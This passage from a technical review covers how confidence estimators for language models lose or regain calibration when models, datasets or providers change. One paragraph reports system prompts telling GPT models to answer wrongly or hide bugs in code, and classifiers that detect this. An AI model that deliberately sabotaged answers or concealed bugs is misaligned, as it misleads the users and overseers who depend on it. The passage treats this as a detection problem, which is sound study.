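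The most useful features differed between datasets but were similar across models. For all four models, the most useful feature on SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage, was the similarity of answers after sentences had been shuffled. On trivia questions without a passage, it was the similarity of repeated samples. This explains why moving the estimator between models was easy, and it suggests that moving it between datasets would be harder, as Pedapati and colleagues expected. They too reported ECE only for regressions tested on the same model they were trained on, where it was between 0.01 and 0.06 for question answering.

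### Self-knowledge or cues from the dataset

An estimator may work because the target model contains information about its own reliability that affects its probabilities. Researchers call this self-knowledge. Or the estimator may use cues that anyone could observe, such as the subject of the question, its difficulty or the wording of the answer. If a trained estimator relies mostly on self-knowledge, it should keep working when the same target model is tested on a new dataset. If it relies mostly on cues, it should keep working for other target models on the same dataset but fail on new datasets.

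In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested self-knowledge by fine-tuning Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU exam questions were right. Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Qwen also answers more of the questions correctly (83.5% against 78.3%), and this ability evidently helped more than having written the answer.

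That result makes sense because, as *On Calibration of Large Language Models* points out, whether a written answer is right no longer depends on the model that wrote it. A model's knowledge of itself should matter more for predicting whether it *will* answer a question correctly, so Xiao and colleagues repeated the test without showing the answer. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

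This second comparison is weak evidence. Llama answered about 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been as accurate as either model. Accuracy can therefore hardly reveal an advantage in self-knowledge here, even if there is one, and AUROC would have been more informative. The plain-language summary of *Generalized Correctness Models* also limits the conclusion to several tested settings.

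Xiao and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the questions, answers and correctness labels of eight target models, with the target model's name in the prompt. They compared it with versions trained on only one target model's answers and with a yes-probability obtained without training.

| Predictor of correctness on MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC | ECE | Gemma-3-27B: AUROC | ECE |
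|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-probability, untrained | 0.807 | 0.219 | 0.707 | 0.197 |
| Trained on that model's answers | 0.857 | 0.017 | 0.811 | 0.037 |
| Trained on eight models' answers | 0.890 | 0.023 | 0.865 | 0.029 |

Adding answers from seven other models to the training data improved the ranking for both targets, which would be hard to explain if predicting correctness depended mainly on a model's private knowledge of itself. Part of the gain may come from the amount of data, since the combined version was trained on eight times as many examples as each single-model version. The method also carried over to Qwen3-32B, which was absent from training. Its ECE there was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for that model's own probabilities.

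Moving to a different dataset was harder because the estimator's ranking carried over but its calibration did not. A version trained on exam questions ranked trivia answers better than one trained on trivia, but it needed recalibration on 5% of the trivia data, about 700 answers, to match the other's ECE and accuracy. The untrained yes-probability can also rank better on a dataset where its calibration is worse. For Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was higher on database queries than on exam questions (0.891 against 0.807), but its ECE was worse (0.352 against 0.219).

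Xiao and colleagues also removed parts of the input to find out what the predictions depended on. The question, the chosen option and the full response each contributed, and the phrasing of the response mattered a good deal. The predictions transferred between models partly because the same kinds of question are hard for different models.

These results support the cue explanation over self-knowledge, but they come from an eight-billion-parameter model that reads the question and the answer. The evidence is mixed for a small estimator that receives only probabilities, since it has no knowledge of the world and cannot check the answer. The features in Pedapati and colleagues' work lost little between models, as the cue explanation predicts. QueRE lost about as much between model sizes (0.06 and 0.11) as between datasets (0.06 and 0.10), so neither explanation alone fits it well. Sentences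 about rain were also useful as prompts, which suggests that QueRE's features measure more than the target model's assessment of its answer.

A cue can reflect real difficulty rather than an artefact. If obscure questions are hard for every model, an estimator that detects obscurity will rank answers well for many target models. The right confidence still depends on the model. Suppose a weak model gets 90% of common questions and 30% of obscure ones right, while a strong model gets 98% and 80%. An estimator trained on the weak model would rank the strong model's answers sensibly, but it would give a confidence of 0.3 to answers that are right 80% of the time. This would explain why estimators often keep their AUROC but lose their calibration in a new setting.

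### When a provider changes the model

The target model can also change without the developer's knowledge, because a provider can replace or compress the model behind a service. Compression often means quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Sam and colleagues found that QueRE's features are very sensitive to such changes. They trained linear classifiers to tell, from the features of a single answer, which version of a model had produced it. The table gives the classifiers' AUROC on SQuAD.

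| Versions compared | One yes-probability | QueRE |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-3B, 4-bit and 32-bit | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA3-3B, 16-bit and 32-bit | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA3-8B, 4-bit and 32-bit | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| LLaMA3-8B, 16-bit and 32-bit | 0.54 | 0.97 |

The features also separated models of different sizes almost perfectly. A classifier distinguishing GPT-4o-mini from GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA3 models had an AUROC of 0.998.

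Sam and colleagues did not test a confidence estimator before and after quantization, so the effects on one can only be inferred. If a classifier can use features to distinguish two versions of a model, $P(x)$ has changed, and the estimator receives combinations of values that were rare or absent in its training data. This can happen even if the answers barely change, as one would expect between 16 and 32 bits.

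A small change in a saturated feature can noticeably change the estimator's confidence. Suppose a yes-probability had a mean of 0.998 and a standard deviation of 0.001 in training, and the estimator gives the standardised feature a weight of 0.5. If the mean falls to 0.996 after an update, the standardised feature falls by 2 on average and the log-odds by 1, which lowers a confidence of 0.88 to 0.73. If the change is the same for every answer, AUROC stays the same, so a developer who monitors only AUROC would miss it.

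A detectable change in the features may leave the estimator unaffected. A classifier can use any difference in the features to tell two models apart, but the estimator is affected only by changes along its own weights. A classifier can distinguish the 8B and 70B versions of LLaMA3 almost perfectly, yet a regression trained on the 8B model ranked the 70B model's answers with an AUROC of 0.83. A detectable change is therefore a reason to measure calibration again, but it does not prove that calibration has been lost.

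Changing the instructions can matter too, even when the model stays the same. Adding "You are a helpful and cautious assistant" to GPT-4o-mini's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) barely changed the features, and a classifier could detect the addition with only 54% accuracy. When system prompts told GPT models to answer questions wrongly or to hide bugs in code, classifiers detected this with 87% to 100% accuracy. An estimator trained on the honest version would then face a much lower base rate of correct answers, and replies to the follow-up questions may no longer mean what they did in training.

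## Ways to restore calibration in a new setting

If an estimator still ranks answers well in a new setting, a developer can adjust its confidence values without changing their order. If it no longer ranks them well, it needs new weights or new features. In either case, the developer's options depend on the data available in the new setting.

| Data from the new setting | Remedy | Assumption | Case that breaks it |
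|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of labelled answers | Retrain the estimator | The labelled answers are a fair sample | Users mostly report wrong answers |
| 16 to 50 labelled answers | Refit only the calibration map | The old scores still rank answers | The ranking has failed too |
| Labelled examples in the prompt | Learn from the target model's errors on them | The examples resemble the new question | Someone picked unusually clear examples |
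| Unlabelled answers | Estimate the new base rate | Only the base rate has changed | Scores fell for another reason |
| Unlabelled answers | Reweight the old labelled answers | Equal features imply an equal chance of being right | Old and new answers barely overlap |
| Unlabelled answers | Fit the map to a richer estimator's predictions | That estimator's errors cancel out at each score | It is overconfident throughout |
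| Unlabelled questions, each answered twice | Fit the map to agreement | Agreement tracks correctness | The target model repeats its mistakes |
| Nothing | Abstain when the features are unusual | Badly calibrated answers look unusual | The base rate falls but the features look familiar |

### Refitting with labelled answers

Retraining can restore the ranking as well as the calibration. It would recover the AUROC that QueRE lost when Sam and colleagues transferred it between datasets. In Srey and colleagues' tests, about 128 to 256 labels were enough for a useful AUROC.

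The labelled answers have to be representative of the answers to come. For example, if 70% of a service's answers are right, but users report half of the wrong answers and confirm only a tenth of the right ones, only 32% of the labelled answers will be right. An estimator trained on them will be far too pessimistic.

Refitting only the calibration map takes fewer labels. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of small decision models, Li and Yang recovered most of the lost calibration by fitting a temperature or Platt scaling to 50 labelled answers from the new setting. The survey attributes this to the ranking of answers by confidence, which transfers well even when the confidence values do not. That was roughly true of QueRE, but not of the BERT model that Zheng and colleagues moved from company filings to news. A new map would give most of that model's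 extractions a confidence near the base rate of 39%, which is calibrated but of little use for choosing between them.

As few as 16 labels from a new domain can help restore calibration. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had 13 language models judge short answers in eight domains, from grade-school mathematics to summaries, and state their confidence that each answer was right. They then tested 1,176 transfers of calibration maps between domains. Platt scaling fitted on the old domain did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new one. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the two methods differ in the function fitted as well as the source of the labels, and each test used only 24 answers.

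Temperature scaling needs few labels because it fits a single number, but it cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. Platt scaling can, but it has to estimate the new accuracy from the labels, and an estimate from 16 answers can have a standard error of 0.125.

### Using the labelled examples already in the prompt

Developers often put labelled examples in a prompt to show a language model how to classify something. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) uses these examples as a small test set. The language model reads from left to right, so the method can record its prediction for each example before the label appears. A small trained network, CalibFormer, compares these predictions with the labels to estimate the chance that the next prediction is right.

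At each position, CalibFormer receives five numbers:

- the probability of the likeliest label
- the probability of the second likeliest label
- whether the previous prediction was right (1 or 0)
- the probability $g$ that the target model gave to the previous example's true label
- the squared error on that label, $(1-g)^2$

The first position has no predecessor, so its last three numbers are the neutral values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Here are the features for an invented prompt with three labelled comments and one new comment.

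| Comment | Prediction | True label | Top probability | Second | Previous right | Previous $g$ | Previous squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toxic | toxic | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | toxic | harmless | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | harmless | harmless | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| New | toxic | unknown | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.0225 |

The target model got one of three tries wrong, with a probability of 0.90 on the wrong answer, so 0.92 is probably too high for the new comment. CalibFormer learns how far to lower it. It is a transformer with 12 layers and only 0.61 million weights, and each position can draw on all earlier ones. The software then finds the temperature that makes the most likely label's probability equal to the confidence CalibFormer returns, and applies that temperature to the other labels too.

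Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer once, on the predictions of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b) for ten classification tasks, including news topics, emotions and toxic chat. They counted the loss only from the sixth position onward. Earlier positions offer little evidence about the target model's errors, so training on them would have rewarded the network for memorising how hard each task is.

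The three models were overconfident in similar ways, so Dhar and colleagues also altered the training data. They softened some predictions with a random temperature and replaced some true labels with labels drawn from a softened version of the model's distribution. Mild softening imitates a nearly calibrated model, and strong softening imitates a confident one that is often wrong. The approach assumes that a new combination of model and task will resemble one of these patterns.

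The tests used four other models and eight other tasks, although Gemini-2.5-flash was tested on only four of the tasks. The table gives average ECE, with examples chosen either at random or for their similarity to the new input. Temperature scaling used the same examples, and the table shows the better of two fitting methods.

| Target model | Random: uncorrected | Temperature | CalibFormer | Similar: uncorrected | Temperature | CalibFormer |
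|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 | 0.183 | 0.084 | 0.061 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.180 | 0.068 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.102 | 0.066 | 0.040 |

CalibFormer reduced ECE from 0.122 to 0.045 for Gemini with random examples. Temperature scaling achieved about 70% of that reduction, so most of the benefit came from having labelled examples at all. A method that always returned the target model's accuracy on the examples might also achieve a fairly low ECE, but it couldn't rank answers by how likely they were to be correct. CalibFormer also lowered the Brier score, summed over all labels, from 0.432 to 0.381 on the three open models.

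### What task-specific features do to transfer

Dhar and colleagues then changed one part of CalibFormer at a time and averaged ECE over the three open models and all eight new tasks.

| Version | ECE |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.181 |
| Full CalibFormer | 0.054 |
| Only confidence and previous correctness | 0.055 |
| With text embeddings added | 0.085 |
| With shuffled text embeddings added | 0.057 |
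| Trained on half of the datasets | 0.058 |
| Logistic regression on summary features | 0.057 |
| Plain network on summary features | 0.058 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.111 |

Text embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each input. Adding them raised ECE from 0.054 to 0.085, although they gave the network more information. With embeddings, the network can recognise a news story or an emotional message and learn how often the target models were right about such texts. What it learns this way applies to the training tasks, none of which resembles a medical exam question.

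The shuffled version supports this explanation. For each training prompt, Dhar and colleagues picked a new random order and applied it to the numbers in every embedding. This preserved how similar each example was to the new input, but the network could no longer recognise a subject. ECE fell back to 0.057, so the similarity information apparently neither harmed calibration nor improved it.

The choice of network mattered much less than the choice of features. A logistic regression on summaries of the same predictions came within 0.004 of the transformer. For a small estimator that has to work on new tasks, features that describe the target model's behavior therefore seem better than features that describe the question's topic. On a familiar task, topic can be more useful, since Fedorova and colleagues improved the Brier score there by calibrating within topics.

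CalibFormer handles only classification, not free-form answers, because the software must be able to list every possible label and check each example. The method also needs labelled examples, and the tests drew them from the same dataset as the new inputs. If a developer picked examples for their clarity, the target model would look more reliable than it is. CalibFormer can also slightly worsen calibration when the target model is already well calibrated. For Qwen3.5-9B on Amazon reviews, it raised ECE from 0.043 to 0.063 with similar examples, while temperature scaling raised it to 0.073.

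### Estimating a changed base rate without labels

The label-shift formula needs the new base rate. A developer can estimate it from labelled answers, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 35% of answers are right, 50 labels give a 95% interval from about 22% to 48%. In the earlier example, where the estimator returned 0.90 and had a training base rate of 70%, the corrected confidence could range from 0.52 to 0.78.

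An iterative method that Afrin and Shihab credit to Saerens and colleagues (2002) needs only unlabelled scores. It corrects every confidence for the current estimate of the base rate, uses the average of the corrected confidences as the next estimate, and repeats. In the earlier two-value example, 80 of the 180 answers on the new task had a confidence of 0.9 and 100 had 0.3. Starting from the old base rate of 0.70, the first four estimates are 0.57, 0.48, 0.43 and 0.40, and they settle at the true value of 0.35.

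The method works there because only the base rate has changed. Suppose instead that 70% of the new answers are right, as before, but that they are longer and score lower for that reason alone. The scores could be the same, 80 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.3, and the method would again estimate a base rate of 0.35. No method can distinguish the two cases using only these answers. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that, without assumptions about the new setting, some pairs of settings look identical, and any method will have a calibration error of at least 0.25 on one of the two.

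Correcting for the true base rate does not always restore calibration. In Cao's audit of coding agents, predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were still about 0.14 too confident after correction with its true success rate.

### Reweighting old answers or borrowing predictions

Under covariate shift, the old labels remain valid but come in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects this by giving each old answer the weight

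$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

and fitting the map to the weighted answers. To estimate the weights, a developer can train a classifier to tell old answers from new ones. If there are equally many of each and the classifier gives an old answer a 0.8 chance of being new, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. With exact weights, Afrin and Shihab prove, the weighted loss on the old data equals the loss in the new setting.

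The weights become useless when few old answers resemble new ones. Dey and colleagues measured this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, for 500 labelled questions and two models with three billion parameters. The effective sample size was about 200 when the questions changed from easy to harder problems in the MATH collection. It was between 27 and 46 when they changed from GSM8K to MATH, and between 8 and 25 when they changed from history and general knowledge to science. In the last two cases, the classifier separated old and new questions almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99.

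Dey and colleagues propose a method, PAIC, that avoids such weights. They train a richer estimator on labelled answers from the old setting, using summaries of the target model's activations as well as its token probabilities. This estimator then predicts correctness for unlabelled answers in the new setting. Isotonic regression fits a map from the original score to these predictions, and the deployed program uses only the score and the map. This suits cases where the activation summaries are available offline but not when the service runs.

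The richer estimator may be wrong about individual answers as long as its errors average to zero at each value of the original score. In a simulation, three estimators had the same mean squared error. Two had errors that cancelled out, and with 2,000 unlabelled questions the calibration maps built from them came within 0.00004 of the best possible squared error. The third estimator was 0.08 too high for every answer. Its map's squared error was 0.0064 (0.08 squared) above the best possible, and more unlabelled questions would not have reduced this gap.

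The table gives the mean squared error in five of the six real transfers. Every method used 500 labelled questions from the old setting, except the map in the fifth column, which used 250 labelled questions from the new one.

| Transfer and model | Original score | Old map | PAIC | Map from new labels | Richer estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to harder MATH, Qwen | 0.229 | 0.210 | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.139 |
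| GSM8K to MATH, Llama | 0.247 | 0.238 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.200 |
| GSM8K to MATH, Qwen | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.165 | 0.160 | 0.148 |
| History to science, Llama | 0.325 | 0.099 | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| History to science, Qwen | 0.253 | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.074 |

Across all six transfers, PAIC's error was 4.9% to 16.4% lower than the old map's, and PAIC nearly matched the map fitted to new labels. The richer estimator did better still when used directly, even without labels from the new setting, because it has information about individual answers that no map of a single score can supply. But rich features can also transfer badly. When Sam and colleagues moved linear models on activations between datasets, the models' AUROC fell to that of guessing.

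PAIC did less well elsewhere. On invented stock-counting problems with reworded questions, it did better than the alternative in none of six planned comparisons and clearly worse in four. On harder mathematics problems scored by a trained estimator, PAIC lowered Llama's squared error overall but raised it for prealgebra.

A tiny change in the map can also change many decisions. In the same mathematics test, a program accepted Qwen's answers at a confidence of 0.90 or more. Refitting PAIC on the harder problems lowered the highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.

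### Calibrating to agreement between two answers

A developer can also recalibrate without correctness labels. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel sample two answers to each unlabelled question and record 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise. They then use isotonic regression to map the first answer's score to the chance of agreement.

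One pair of answers is weak evidence about a single question, but the map averages over many pairs. If 50 answers have scores near 0.95 and 35 of them agree with a second sample, the map gives such scores a confidence of 0.7. After the map is fitted, the target model needs to answer each new question only once. The method, BASC, has two versions. One uses the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities as the score. The other trains a logistic regression on the target model's activations to predict agreement, then fits the map to the regression's output.

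The tests covered nine reasoning models, two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of factual questions. The table below gives ECE measured against correctness. The unlabelled questions came from the same dataset as the test questions in the first two columns, and from other languages or datasets in the last three.

| Confidence | Same data: mathematics | Same data: factual | New languages | New mathematics set | New factual set |
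|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| BASC, token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| BASC, trained score | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

On familiar data, the token-probability version had the lowest ECE of the single-answer methods on both kinds of questions. When it was moved from one mathematics set to the other, its ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the raw probabilities it was meant to correct. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the link between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. The trained score transferred better, with an ECE slightly below that of the raw probabilities. It also ranked answers somewhat better on familiar data, with an average AUROC of 0.685 compared with 0.647.

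A developer who can collect questions in the new setting can avoid these losses by refitting the estimator, which requires no labels. In the tests, the token-probability version used 400 questions and two responses to each. Refitting on that many new questions would restore the conditions of the first two columns.

Zollo and colleagues prove that, as the number of questions grows, the confidences come to match the true rate of agreement. The proof applies only to questions from the same source and does not cover correctness. If a target model gives the same answer 90% of the time but is right half of the time, a confidence of 0.9 matches its agreement rate exactly and is 0.4 higher than its accuracy. This is a risk with common misconceptions, as Tian and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA showed.

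*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that also needs no labels but trains the target model itself on the new questions, with separate rewards for the answer and the stated confidence. The training targets lag behind the model's current predictions, which reduces the risk that the model reinforces its own latest guesses. The method improved both accuracy and confidence estimates on the new tasks, but it works only if the developer can train the model.

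### Abstaining outside the training range

Sometimes the developer has no data from the new setting in advance and can only decide what to do with each answer as it arrives. One option is to abstain when the features lie outside the range seen in training, where the estimator's output is mostly guesswork. For example, a logistic regression with a weight of 1 on a standardised feature and a constant of zero gives a confidence of 0.88 when the feature is 2 and 0.998 when it is 6, even if no training answer had a value near 6. Isotonic regression, as used in BASC, instead gives every score beyond the fitted range the confidence at the nearest end of that range.

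Checking each feature separately causes too many false alarms. With 50 independent features, each of which falls outside its normal range for 1% of familiar answers, the program would abstain on 39% of familiar answers. Separate checks also miss unusual combinations. Suppose that the yes-probabilities for "Are you sure?" and "Would you change your answer?" have a correlation of −0.9 in training. An answer for which both are 1.5 standard deviations above average is odd, although neither value is. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlations into account:

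$$D^2 = (x - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the vector of training means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. For this answer, $D^2$ is 45. If the features are normally distributed, 99% of familiar answers have a $D^2$ below 9.2. An answer with one value 1.5 above average and the other 1.5 below has a $D^2$ of 2.4.

Unusual features and bad calibration do not always occur together. In the two-value example of label shift, every answer on the new task had a confidence that was common in training, so a range check would accept them all. Yet a confidence of 0.9 was 0.225 too high. Conversely, a strict check on QueRE's features might reject every answer from a larger LLaMA3 model, although the estimator trained on a smaller one still ranked those answers fairly well.

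Varied training data makes a new setting less likely to fall outside the range the data covers. When Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on half as many datasets, its ECE on new tasks rose from 0.054 to 0.058.

### How many labels a check needs

A developer can fit several of these repairs without labels, but needs labels to check whether they worked. The easiest check is to measure the target model's accuracy in the new setting and trust the old map if accuracy has hardly changed, but Afrin and Shihab prove that this check can fail completely. Suppose half of the answers have a confidence of 0.75 and half 0.25, and both values are calibrated in the old setting. If the first half is right 25% of the time in the new setting and the second half 75%, overall accuracy is still 50%, but every confidence is off by 0.5.

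In their experiments, the change in accuracy had a correlation of only 0.25 with failure after transfer, and this fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. They also built a test that can show, with a chosen level of certainty, that an old map's calibration error exceeds a limit. Even with 1,024 labels, it detected only 13% of failures, because its formula subtracts a large allowance for chance from the measured gap. With one map, 95% certainty and 1,024 labels from each setting, that allowance is about 0.30, so the test can detect only very large errors.

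It takes fewer labels to show that a new map is better than the old score. Dey and colleagues treat this as a series of bets. For each labelled question, let $D$ be the new map's squared error minus the old score's, and let $B$ be the largest value that $D$ could take. A stake of 1 is multiplied by

$$1 - s\,\frac{D}{B}$$

where $s$ is the fraction at risk. If the new map is no better, the expected factor is at most 1, so the stake reaches 20 with a probability of at most 1 in 20. A developer who adopts the map only at 20 therefore makes a false adoption at most 5% of the time. If $s$ is 0.5 and $D/B$ is −0.1 for every question, the stake grows by 5% each time and passes 20 after 62 questions. Real differences vary from question to question, so the test takes longer. The full procedure averages over five values of $s$ and raises the bar when there are several candidate maps.

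In simulations, the betting test needed 250 to 1,000 labelled questions to adopt a better candidate at least 80% of the time, while a standard test with the same guarantee needed 500 to 2,000. Dey and colleagues also compared the tests on real answers. With 500 questions, the betting test adopted an improvement in 79% of cases and the standard test in 38%. Each question came with eight labelled answers, so the labelling took more work than these counts suggest. Over 99% of the betting test's adoptions were of an estimator with richer features rather than a new map.

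An audit checks for errors that remain after a repair. In a simulated case, the confidences are right on average at every level, but too low for half of the answers and too high by the same amount for the other half. The table shows how often the audit of Dey and colleagues detected this error, with one answer per question and a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

| Hidden error | Audit | 100 labels | 500 labels | 2,000 labels |
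|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | All combinations of group and score | 13% | 44% | 98% |
| 0.05 | The suspected group only | 19% | 65% | 99.8% |
| 0.10 | All combinations of group and score | 36% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.10 | The suspected group only | 60% | 99.8% | 100% |

With 500 labels, the accuracy of each half has a standard error of about 0.03, so an error of 0.05 is hard to detect. Knowing which group to suspect makes detection noticeably easier. An audit that used only the confidences and ignored the groups flagged an error about 5% of the time, regardless of the number of labels, because the two errors cancel at each confidence.

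The audits also found a large error in real data. After the move from GSM8K to MATH, one group of 510 unusually long answers from Qwen had an average confidence of 0.92, but only 1.2% were right. Dey and colleagues inspected 20 of these answers, and all had hit the 1,024-token limit before reaching a final answer. A simple rule that flags answers of exactly 1,024 tokens catches nearly the same group.
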